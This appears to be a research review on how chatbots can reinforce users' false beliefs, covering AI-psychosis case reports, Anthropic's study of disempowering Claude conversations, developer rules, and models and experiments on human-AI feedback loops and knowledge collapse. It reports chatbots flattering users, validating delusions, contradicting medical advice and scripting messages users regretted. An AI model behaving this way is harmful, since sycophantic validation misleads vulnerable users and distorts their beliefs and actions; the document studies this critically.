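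*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. His chat records appeared to show the chatbot supporting his delusions and contradicting medical advice. The diagnosis was mania caused by substance use, so the chatbot may have worsened his condition but probably didn't start it.

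In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who believed she had special powers and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, starting three months before she went to hospital. The chatbot had wrongly told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a cold, a mild fever and confusion, and hadn't slept at all, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes as well.

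Chat records are better evidence than a patient's memory because they show who introduced an idea and how the other side responded. They can't show whether the person would have become ill anyway. Heavy chatbot use may also be a result of becoming unwell. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that existing vulnerabilities and patterns of use interact with chatbot features such as sycophancy, which would make a single cause hard to isolate.

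### Why nobody knows the rate

Chandra and colleagues cite the Human Line Project, which has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, and press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These reports show that delusional spiralling can happen, but not how common it is, because they depend on who comes forward and don't count people who had similar conversations without harm. They also don't show how many of those affected would have developed delusions without a chatbot.

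OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a figure that Shah and Morrin cite with caveats. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. The estimate hasn't been peer reviewed, and it counts signs in conversations, whatever caused them. Any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis or mania, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about what they are experiencing.

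To find out whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers would have to compare new cases among chatbot users with those among similar non-users. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users, so none could provide this comparison.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

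The best information on how often ordinary conversations become worrying comes from Anthropic's own records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values.

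To protect privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations. A small Claude model first removed plainly irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the study, a user with general symptoms fears a rare disease. The potential for distorted beliefs is "none" if Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the user's diagnosis without caveats.

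Anthropic gives approximately these rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

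The severe rates are so low that small rating errors could change them a lot. When the researchers compared Opus 4.5's ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level of each other. By that standard, the two ratings agree even if the model rates a conversation "severe" and a person rates it "moderate". If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for most of the reported 1 in 1,300. The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations that should have stayed in. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

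The content of the conversations is more informative about the fast loop. When users' beliefs were at risk, the most common problem was Claude validating what the user already thought, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED". It rarely invented facts, so a ban on false statements would leave much of the problem in place, as it did in the simulation. Most groups of these conversations also escalated, with users adding to their theory after each confirmation. The fast loop would produce this pattern, but conversations that escalate are also more likely to reach the "moderate" or "severe" level and so be included in this part of the analysis.

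Conversations that could distort value judgements or actions mostly stayed at the same level. A typical user repeatedly asked whether a partner was being manipulative, or asked what to text back and then returned for the next message. Anthropic stresses that these users weren't passive victims, because they asked for the verdicts and scripts and usually accepted them with little resistance.

"Potential" is a judgement about what a conversation could do to someone, but the researchers also looked for signs that it had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted in ways that didn't fit their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. One recurring comment was "it wasn't me". Sharma and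 colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a saved note carried a false belief into the next one.

### A developer studying its own product

Only Anthropic could have done this study, because only it has the conversations. The two lead researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, and the other two with the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. The study also used Anthropic's own models to rate its models' behaviour. If Opus 4.5 rates a certain kind of flattery as normal, it may miss it in another Claude model's replies.

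The study is listed as a poster for ICML 2026, but conference reviewers normally judge a paper without access to private conversations like these. The company has an interest in low rates, but it published unflattering findings and released its rating instructions so that other companies could run the same analysis. The rates may well differ for other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different users.

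The problem seems to be growing. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for it increased, most sharply around June 2025. The increase may not reflect a change in Claude. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, people may have less reason to rate ordinary conversations, which would leave a larger share of personal ones in the sample.

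### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules relevant to these problems. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid flattery and support people's independent thinking. The company accepts that people will rely on Claude, but wants that reliance to be something they would endorse on reflection.

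OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The February 2025 version of the Spec says the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything and may politely push back when a request goes against the user's interests. In October 2025, OpenAI added that models should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress.

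Anthropic and OpenAI both reject agreement for its own sake, but they approach dependence differently. Anthropic's test depends on what a person would think after reflection. Someone might be happy never to learn to write code and yet regret letting Claude write her letters to her sister. This distinction seems sensible, but it is hard to apply in a conversation, where the model may know only that she wants the letter now. It is easier to check whether a reply encourages someone to talk to friends, as OpenAI's rule would suggest, but a user can have plenty of friends and still let a chatbot make her decisions.

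Respecting the user's judgement can also conflict with pushing back. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version, it emphasised that AI should let people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. A user with an odd theory about physics may want that freedom, but at first the model can't easily distinguish that user from someone at the start of a spiral.

### Whether models follow the rules

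Written rules matter only if training makes models follow them. The available tests measure behaviour the rules discourage, but mostly in models older than the current rules. Cheng and colleagues found widespread sycophancy in 11 models, and the conversations with Claude took place a month before Anthropic published its constitution. The scoping review describes a test by Yeung and colleagues in which simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts. Chatbots reinforced these to varying degrees, and more readily when the user only hinted at the delusion. A model that does well on tests with obvious delusions may therefore still reinforce the delusions of someone who describes them more cautiously.

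Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but hasn't disappeared. It also says that reducing sycophancy won't be enough, because users contribute to the problem when they ask for a verdict or a script.

The greatest difficulty is that users often prefer the behaviour the rules discourage. Participants in the experiments on quarrels rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the approving adviser more. Among the rated conversations with Claude, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. People choose which conversations to rate, and a lonely person may give a thumbs-up because the answer helped. But a company that uses such ratings to train its models or judge new versions will be under pressure to weaken its own rules. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update for much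 the same reason.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would correct this. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest barely changed how common disempowering answers were, so the reward model didn't strongly reflect the users' preference, but didn't counteract it either.

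Companies could ask for ratings later, after users have seen the results. This might work for actions, because users who showed signs of having acted against their values gave below-average ratings. It wouldn't work as well for beliefs. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

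## What happens in theory when models and users keep learning from each other

A false belief that grows in one conversation can affect later language models only if developers train them on text or ratings from people who hold it. Each cycle takes months, and nobody has followed a population through many of them. Researchers have instead used equations and simulations, the earliest of which did not include people, to work out where the cycle would lead if it kept repeating.

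### Models trained on their own output

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 for the damage that builds up when models train on text from earlier versions of themselves. Their paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2024. According to Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), they distinguished two stages: models first lose rare material, and later their output narrows to something unlike the original data. In one example, successive versions of OPT-125m, a small and now very old model, had to continue a passage about medieval church towers. The earliest version wrote more about architecture, while the ninth-generation version listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

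Rare material disappears first because each generation of models learns from a limited sample. Suppose one in 1,000 documents written by a model mentions a folk remedy, and the next model trains on 1,000 of that model's documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the remedy, in which case no later generation can learn about it.

This assumes that developers throw away the older data each time, but they could keep it. In a reply cited by *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) propose accumulating real and machine-made data instead of replacing one with the other.

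Keeping older documents in the training data helps preserve variety. Suppose half of 100 original documents use one wording and half use another, and each generation of the model writes 100 more. Variety here is the chance that two documents picked at random use different wordings. If each generation trains only on the previous generation's documents, variety falls by an average of 1% each time, and about 63% of it is gone after 100 generations. If each generation trains on everything written so far, each new batch is a smaller share of the pool, so the total expected loss stays below 1% however many generations follow.

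Keeping the old data works so well here because the losses are random. A wording that becomes rarer in one generation may become more common again in the next. But when people choose which outputs to keep, their preference shifts the data in the same direction every time.

### Users who choose what the next model learns

Wei and colleagues put that choice into their equations. In each round, a model produces several candidate outputs and a user keeps one, perhaps by posting it or giving it a good rating. Users are more likely to keep outputs that fit their preferences, and with two candidates the chance follows the Bradley-Terry formula, as in a reward model. Developers then train the next model on the outputs that users kept, with or without some reference data:

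next share = r × share in the reference data + (1 − r) × current share × selection advantage

The fraction of reference data is r. An output's selection advantage is above 1 if users keep it more often than they would by picking at random, and below 1 if they keep it less often.

Suppose there are only two possible outputs, A and B, users choose A over B 60% of the time, and their preferences never change. If A's current share is p, both candidates are A with probability p², and one is A and the other B with probability 2p(1 − p). Without reference data, this gives

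next share of A = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

A's share starts at 50% and rises to 55%, 60% and 65% in the first three rounds. It passes 75% in the sixth round and 90% in the eleventh, and it keeps rising towards 100% because each round starts from the previous round's output and applies the same preference again. This happens even though nobody wanted B to disappear, and users who choose B 40% of the time might well be sorry to lose it.

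Accumulating data only slows this down. If the original 50/50 data and every later batch stay in the training set, A takes more than 300 rounds to pass 75%. That might be slow enough not to matter in practice, but A would still eventually dominate.

A fixed supply of fresh reference data does stop it. If half of each round's data is a 50/50 reference set, the equation becomes

next share of A = 0.25 + 0.5 × (p + 0.2p(1 − p))

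A's share now settles at about 55%, even if it starts at 90%. The larger A's share grows, the harder the reference data pulls it back, until the pull cancels the users' preference.

### When preferences follow the model

People may come to like what they see often. Wei and colleagues represent users' preferences as a list of numbers, one for each feature an output can have, such as a tone or a topic. After each round, the preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output:

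new preferences = (1 − drift rate) × old preferences + drift rate × average features of the new output

Users' preferences decide which output becomes dominant if they stay fixed, but if they drift toward what users see, the model's initial mix of outputs can decide it instead. Suppose users at first choose A over B 45% of the time, but the model produces A 80% of the time. B would slowly take over if preferences were fixed. But with a drift rate of 10% and moderately decisive users, A's share falls only to 77% over three rounds, and by then users have seen so much of A that they like it as much as B. After that they prefer A, and its share passes 90% in round 13.

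Wei and colleagues call the general result "winner lock-in". Without reference data, the model ends up producing only one output, and users' preferences match it exactly. Any possible output can be the one that wins, depending on where the system starts.

The theorem behind this is narrower than the name suggests, because it guarantees a win only for an output that the model already produces most of the time and that users already strongly prefer. When the outputs have no features in common, the guarantee applies only if that output starts as more than 87.5% of what the model produces. An output with a smaller share can still win, as in the example above, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

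Drifting preferences also change how much reference data is enough. The table uses the same two outputs and a 50/50 reference set. In the last column, the outputs share no features and users are as decisive as in the example where A overtakes B.

| Reference data in each round | Fixed 60% preference for A | Drifting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% A | 100% A or 100% B |
| 1% | 98% A | 99% A or 99% B |
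| 10% | 79% A | 87% A or 87% B |
| 50% | 55% A | 50% A |

If preferences are fixed, any amount of reference data leads to a single stable mixture. If they drift, the equations give two stable outcomes when reference data makes up less than 20% of the data, and the starting point determines which one occurs. Above 20%, the only stable outcome is an even split. When preferences drift, reference data both limits the winner's share and keeps users exposed to the alternative.

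Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data always produces a single stable outcome. Their proof requires reference data to make up more than five sixths of the data even if users hardly care what they choose, and more than 99.7% if users are as decisive as those in the table. The researchers describe these bounds as worst-case, and 20% is enough for the same users in the two-output case.

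They also tested the process on real image and text generators, with a program making the users' choices. In one run, the simulated users initially liked only pictures of airplanes. Airplanes rose from about 10% of the generated images to more than 95% in 20 rounds, and cats came to dominate in the same way in another run. When 90% of each training set was reference data, all ten kinds of image stayed about equally common.

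These runs are a better test of selection than of drifting preferences. The drift rate was only 1%, so the simulated users' preferences moved at most 18% of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds. Airplanes won mainly because the users wanted airplanes from the start.

### Which reference data, and from where

A developer can choose reference data to protect content the loop would otherwise displace. Wei and colleagues set a target share of at least 8% for each of four kinds of image, which they treated as expensive to collect. A reference set with equal amounts of all ten kinds missed the target when it made up half of the training data and met it at 80%. A set weighted towards the four expensive kinds met the target at 33%, for about two thirds of the cost of the 80% set. The costs were invented, but the same reasoning would apply to a language with few speakers or a rarely discussed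 side of a debate.

This remedy requires data from outside the loop, which may be hard to recognise. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for candidates for the best movie of all time, then writes an article herself. A detector would correctly classify the article as human writing, but the article's substance is still the model's answer. Yakura and colleagues have a similar worry about words people have internalised. Text from before 2022 avoids both problems, but it contains nothing about what has happened since.

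Reference data also keeps the system close to whatever mixture of A and B the data contains, whether or not that mixture is accurate. In these equations, A and B are matters of taste. But if A were a correct account of a disease and B a popular myth, a 50/50 reference set would preserve the myth.

### How a group can lock in a wrong answer

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider questions that do have a right answer. Suppose one AI and some users are estimating the height of a mountain. In every round, each of them takes a new measurement with some random error. Each also receives a summary of what others believed in the previous round, given as an estimate and a degree of confidence. To combine independent estimates by Bayes' rule, you average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones, and add up their confidence.

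How much of someone else's confidence to add depends on trust. At 0 a listener ignores the other's belief, at 1 she counts it as fully as her own, and at 0.1 she counts a tenth of the confidence it claims. Qiu and colleagues arrange these values in a trust matrix. With one AI and three users it looks like this, where each row shows how much one listener trusts each of the others:

| Listener | AI | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
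|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| User 1 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

λ1 is the AI's trust in each user, which represents how strongly it learns from people's preferences, and λ2 is each user's trust in the AI. The zeros between users mean that they never talk to each other.

The users' mistake is to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier estimates. If N counts the AI and all the users, there are N − 1 users. One unit of the AI's confidence adds λ2 units to each user's confidence. In the next round the AI takes λ1 × λ2 units back from each of them, so the original unit returns as

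(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

If this product is below 1, recycled confidence shrinks on every trip and the new measurements eventually outweigh it. If it is above 1, recycled confidence compounds, while the evidence from new measurements grows by only a fixed amount each round. At 1.1, one unit of recycled confidence grows to about 117 after 50 trips. The earliest measurements then dominate, and no amount of later evidence can correct them.

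Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate reaches the truth if the number of users, multiplied by the users' trust in the model and the model's trust in the users, is 1 or less, and that above 1 there is no chance of this. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 each way, the product is exactly 1, so any more trust in either direction would cause lock-in, even though everyone would still discount what they hear by almost 90%.

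But under the theorem, any answer that isn't exactly right is false. Just above the threshold, at 1.1, the equations imply that 100 users would typically lock in an estimate with about a fiftieth of the error of a single measurement. With complete trust in both directions, they would in effect lock in the average of the first round's measurements, with about a tenth of the error of a single measurement. Either estimate might be good enough for a mountain. The problem is that the group becomes certain too early, which is dangerous mainly when the early errors don't cancel out. If most users start with the same mistaken news report, averaging won't remove the mistake, and the correction will arrive when users are already too certain to change their minds.

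The researchers also simulated the loop in words instead of numbers. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play 100 people with opinions on each of four questions from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an expert who summarised the group's views and sent the summary back. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

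That outcome doesn't confirm the theorem. The simulated people received no new evidence that could have corrected them. Also, in the run about the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The equations only average estimates, which wouldn't move a balanced group that far. Perhaps the language model favored one side, or restated each summary a little more strongly than the last.

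### The study behind the "knowledge collapse" reports

A related idea, "knowledge collapse", reached the news in autumn 2026. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) warned that the risk of it was growing, and TechRadar covered the warning in October in *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026). The underlying study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), measures how varied chatbots' answers are but doesn't track any feedback loop.

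Wright and colleagues asked 27 language models about 155 topics in 200 ways and split the answers into 70 million claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated an effective number of different claims. A model that produces four claims equally often scores 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of its output and the others 10% each, it scores about 2.6.

Every model scored lower for variety than a collection of up to 40 Google results per topic. The best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621 and the search results 3,110, so search was 18.7% more varied. NDTV's *Narrower Range, Uniform Responses* reported that GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied, but the scores show it was about 16% less varied. The researchers consider their figure for search a minimum. But hardly anyone reads 40 web pages about a topic, so the comparison reflects what a whole population would see. The score also counts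 false claims as variety.

The headlines left out that variety had increased over three years in every family of models except Qwen. Cawley's own article quotes Isabelle Augenstein, the senior researcher, as saying that knowledge collapse isn't happening yet. NDTV describes the fear that future models will learn partly from AI text that is already less varied, making each generation narrower than the last. The study shows the opposite trend so far, though that doesn't rule out a later reversal.

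### Two ways to lose knowledge

Wright and colleagues take the term "knowledge collapse" from Peterson, who defines it as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of their sense of what is worth looking for. His simulation represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI's sample from the middle, or do nothing. Public knowledge is a curve built from the latest 100 samples. People earn more when their sample brings the public curve closer to the true one, so neglected ideas become more valuable and someone may look for them.

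Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. The gap was smaller when people learned faster which kind of sample had been more worthwhile.

Much of this happens because the simulated AI covers so little. It leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, or over 40% of the curve. When Peterson let it cover two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The loss also keeps growing only if each new generation assumes that what it inherits is all there is. Otherwise, the tails thin out once and then stabilize. A library could therefore prevent collapse in this simulation, as long as people still suspected that it held something the AI had left out.

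Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a different danger, which doesn't require the AI to be narrow or wrong. They start from the fact that people often produce shared knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis, learning about her patient and also adding slightly to medical knowledge. If an AI gives her a good answer about the patient, she has less reason to make the effort, and medicine loses her contribution.

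Each doctor is right to take the advice, because most of the benefit of her effort would have gone to others. But the AI also depends on the shared knowledge. In the equations, if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. A more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, and an intermediate level of accuracy is best. Better ways of sharing what people discover always help.

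*Cognitive Commons* criticises the argument for depending on how sharply people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. It also questions the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI can produce some knowledge by itself, the collapse stops before general knowledge reaches zero. They cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, as a sign that the process has begun. But programmers who no longer post their questions there may still be learning, and may be sharing their knowledge elsewhere.

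### Changing the assumptions

The users in the lock-in equations never talk to each other, and adding conversation between them makes lock-in easier. Suppose 100 users and an AI have a product of 0.5, well below the threshold. If every user also gives every other user a trust of 0.006, the group passes the threshold, because each belief now has more routes back to the person it came from. Real conversation can also reveal those routes, which the equations don't include. Someone who learns that her friend got a claim from the same chatbot has a reason to stop counting it twice.

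The theories differ in whether they leave out outside checks. The users who keep A or B have nothing to check, but those who measure the mountain get new evidence in every round. They still lock in the wrong height because they add the evidence to their old beliefs instead of using it to test them. When a bridge collapses, by contrast, people can reject its design rather than just lower their average opinion of it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people learn from an AI that tracks the population's average. Learning this way takes little effort, but it may not leave the population better off, because copied knowledge goes out of date. People did benefit when they could override the AI and learn for themselves again. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that fact-checking, and abilities that AI doesn't get from people, could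 prevent lock-in.

The assumption about trust matters most. If λ1 stays at 0.1 as more people join, a large enough population will always pass the threshold. Qiu and colleagues admit in a footnote that this is unrealistic, because people give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI gave all its users combined the weight of one independent source, λ1 would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be just λ2. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than their own evidence, regardless of the number of users. Some people may do that on subjects they know little about, but it is a much stronger condition than a trust of 0.1.

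Trust can also change. If the product fell from 1.1 to 0.5 after a scandal, each trip would halve the recycled confidence, and new measurements would eventually bring the group back to the truth. A lock-in therefore lasts only as long as the trust behind it. That trust may last a long time, since people often don't find out when a chatbot was wrong.

These theories mostly assume that everyone uses the same AI. If 100 users with a trust of 0.1 each way split evenly between five separate AIs, the product falls from 1 to 0.2 for each group. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use different equations and find that local AIs trained on nearby or specialised data reliably improve what people learn, while replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one subject. They also find that an AI that updates too quickly on people's beliefs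 no longer reliably improves learning. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also argues for variety among models.

Five chatbots from five companies may not be five separate AIs in this sense, because they learn from many of the same web pages, including pages that contain each other's output. Lock-in could also happen if each user had a personal AI. With a single user, the product is λ1 × λ2, which exceeds 1 if, for example, the AI gives her beliefs the same weight as its own and she trusts it slightly more than herself.

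## Experiments and usage data that test the whole loop

The theories describe what would happen if people and models kept amplifying each other's errors, but they can't show how strongly this happens in practice. The best-known experiment on the question is in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested 1,401 people in all and built a chain in which an AI learned from one group and then influenced another.

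### A chain from people to an AI to other people

Glickman and Sharot began by showing 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each. Participants judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this slight bias came from the first quarter of the trials, when the figure was 57%.

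The researchers then trained a neural network on all 5,000 answers and gave it 300 new arrays, half of which were again more sad. The network classified 65% of all 300 as more sad.

Finally, 50 new people judged arrays, first alone and then with the network. In the second part, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the answer people gave before they saw the network's, because nobody could have copied it. Participants called an average of 49.9% of the arrays more sad when working alone and 56.3% when working with the network. With the network, the share rose from 51% in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last, so people were gradually learning the network's bias.

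The network was a small, eight-layer image classifier that chose between two labels. It produced no language, so its behaviour is a poor guide to a chatbot's. Glickman and Sharot also stopped after the third group and didn't train a second network on the answers of the people the first one influenced.

### Why the network exaggerated the bias

The network became more biased than the people whose answers it was trained on because those answers were noisy. To check this, the researchers trained it again on other sets of labels. The last two columns show by how many percentage points the share of "more sad" answers exceeded 50%.

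| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct labels with a few switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random labels | 50% | 3 | 50 |

A network trained to make as few errors as possible will choose the more common label when the picture doesn't help. Suppose the pictures reveal nothing and 53 of every 100 labels are "more sad". The network does best by always answering "more sad", which turns a 53% majority in the labels into 100% of its answers. This matches 53 of every 100 labels, while giving that answer at random 53% of the time matches only about 50.

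The network trained on people's answers was also slightly more accurate than those people (66% compared with 63%), so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have thought it an improvement.

A language model doesn't have to exaggerate in this way. If it has learned that one word follows 53% of the time and another 47%, and it picks words with those probabilities, it reproduces the original split. It exaggerates if the software always picks the more likely word, or if preference training has widened the gap. The same mechanism could therefore operate in chatbots, but we shouldn't expect the same fivefold increase in bias.

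The figures also give a rough idea of what a longer chain would do. The network turned a bias of 3 points into 15, and the new participants took on about 6 of those 15, so one trip round the loop doubled the original bias. If the same proportions held, the next trip would double it again, much as confidence grows in the lock-in equations when a full trip multiplies it by more than 1. But with the nearly correct labels, the network passed on a bias of 3 points unchanged. People who took on the same fraction of it would end up with a bias of only about 1 point, so the loop would shrink the error. This extrapolates from a single round, but it suggests that such loops are most dangerous where people's own answers are least consistent.

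### The same chain with people only

Glickman and Sharot also replaced the network with people. Fifty participants studied arrays along with the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays each. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the first group's 53%. When another 50 people saw these answers, their judgements hardly changed.

The people in the middle of this chain were much less biased than the network, so this result doesn't show that people resist a biased person better than an equally biased AI. For that reason, the researchers recruited two more groups and misled them about whose answers they were seeing.

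| Who gave the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" answers, in points | Answers changed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

The label had a large effect on whether people changed their answer after seeing a different one. When they thought the different answer came from an AI, they changed theirs about a third of the time, regardless of its true source. The bias they picked up over time depended on both the label and the true source. The network's answers made people more biased even when they believed the answers came from a person.

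Glickman and Sharot suggest that a network's answers are easier to learn from because they are more consistent than people's. If so, lowering people's trust in AI would remove only part of the effect. That would fit with the finding that warnings about slanted autocomplete failed, although the tasks were very different.

### Accurate advice and pictures of financial managers

People can learn accuracy from an AI as well as bias. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were drifting to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn and always gave their own estimate first. One algorithm was always right, another overestimated by 25 points on average, and the last made errors of about the same size in both directions.

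With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their estimates rose by about 2 points, a twelfth of the algorithm's bias. The noisy algorithm had no clear effect on either measure. In two follow-ups, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm and 50 only with the accurate one, and both effects grew with practice. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the two effects were about equally large relative to where people started.

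The researchers wrote the rules for all three algorithms rather than training them on people's answers, so this experiment covers only the link from AI to people. It matters for the loop because it shows that a better model could improve the people who supply the next model's data.

The last experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for photos of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. In the United States, men of all races make up only about 44% of financial managers. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. Fifty of them then saw 100 sets of three generated pictures, for a second and a half each, and then chose again. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns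 instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

Participants knew that the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, so some may have taken them as a hint about the answer without changing their view of the profession. They made their second round of choices right after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say that nobody knows how long the bias lasts. Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop, but nobody retrained Stable Diffusion on the participants' choices.

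### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for the slow loop in real use. They analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over one year through a website offering GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. If models learn their users' beliefs and repeat them back, the range of ideas in users' messages should narrow over time, and should narrow faster each time a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one.

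To measure that range, the researchers had language models extract more than five million concepts from the conversations. They arranged these in a hierarchy, with specific concepts grouped under broader ones. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

For any two concepts, the researchers found the smallest branch that contains both. Unrelated concepts share only the whole tree, while similar ones share a small branch. The score is

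diversity = 1 − ln(average of tree size / branch size) / ln(tree size)

The score ranges from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated. If the tree holds a million concepts and every pair shares a branch of 1,000, the score is 0.5.

This score is very sensitive to repetition. In the same tree, if 99% of pairs were unrelated and 1% were identical, the score would be only about 0.33. A news story that many users mention in the same week could therefore lower it a lot, even if everything else they discuss is as varied as before. The score also measures the variety of subjects rather than opinions. Two users who argue for opposite sides of the abortion debate may contribute the same concept. A falling score would mean that people are bringing fewer subjects to the chatbot, but it wouldn't show that they agree more.

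Over the whole year, the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts fell across GPT-4 conversations and rose across GPT-3.5 ones. The diversity of all concepts taken together fell for both models.

They then tested whether the trend changed on three dates when the website switched to a new version, one of GPT-4 and two of GPT-3.5. The method, a regression kink design, fits one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, and checks whether the slope changes abruptly where they meet. Most other influences, such as a growing user base, should change the slope gradually. On the main measure, the slope decreased at all three switches. This is compatible with the overall rise for GPT-3.5, because a line can keep rising after its slope decreases.

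The result for the second GPT-3.5 update was less reliable. It was significant in only two of the six combinations of measure and data tested, and one of the other four showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

The average could also have changed because different people had started using the site. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users and tested whether each person's range of concepts narrowed as they experienced more updates. They controlled for the user's identity, language and several other factors. The estimated effect was negative on all six measures, but significant on only two. On the main measure, the p-value was 0.07 in an analysis of just 181 people.

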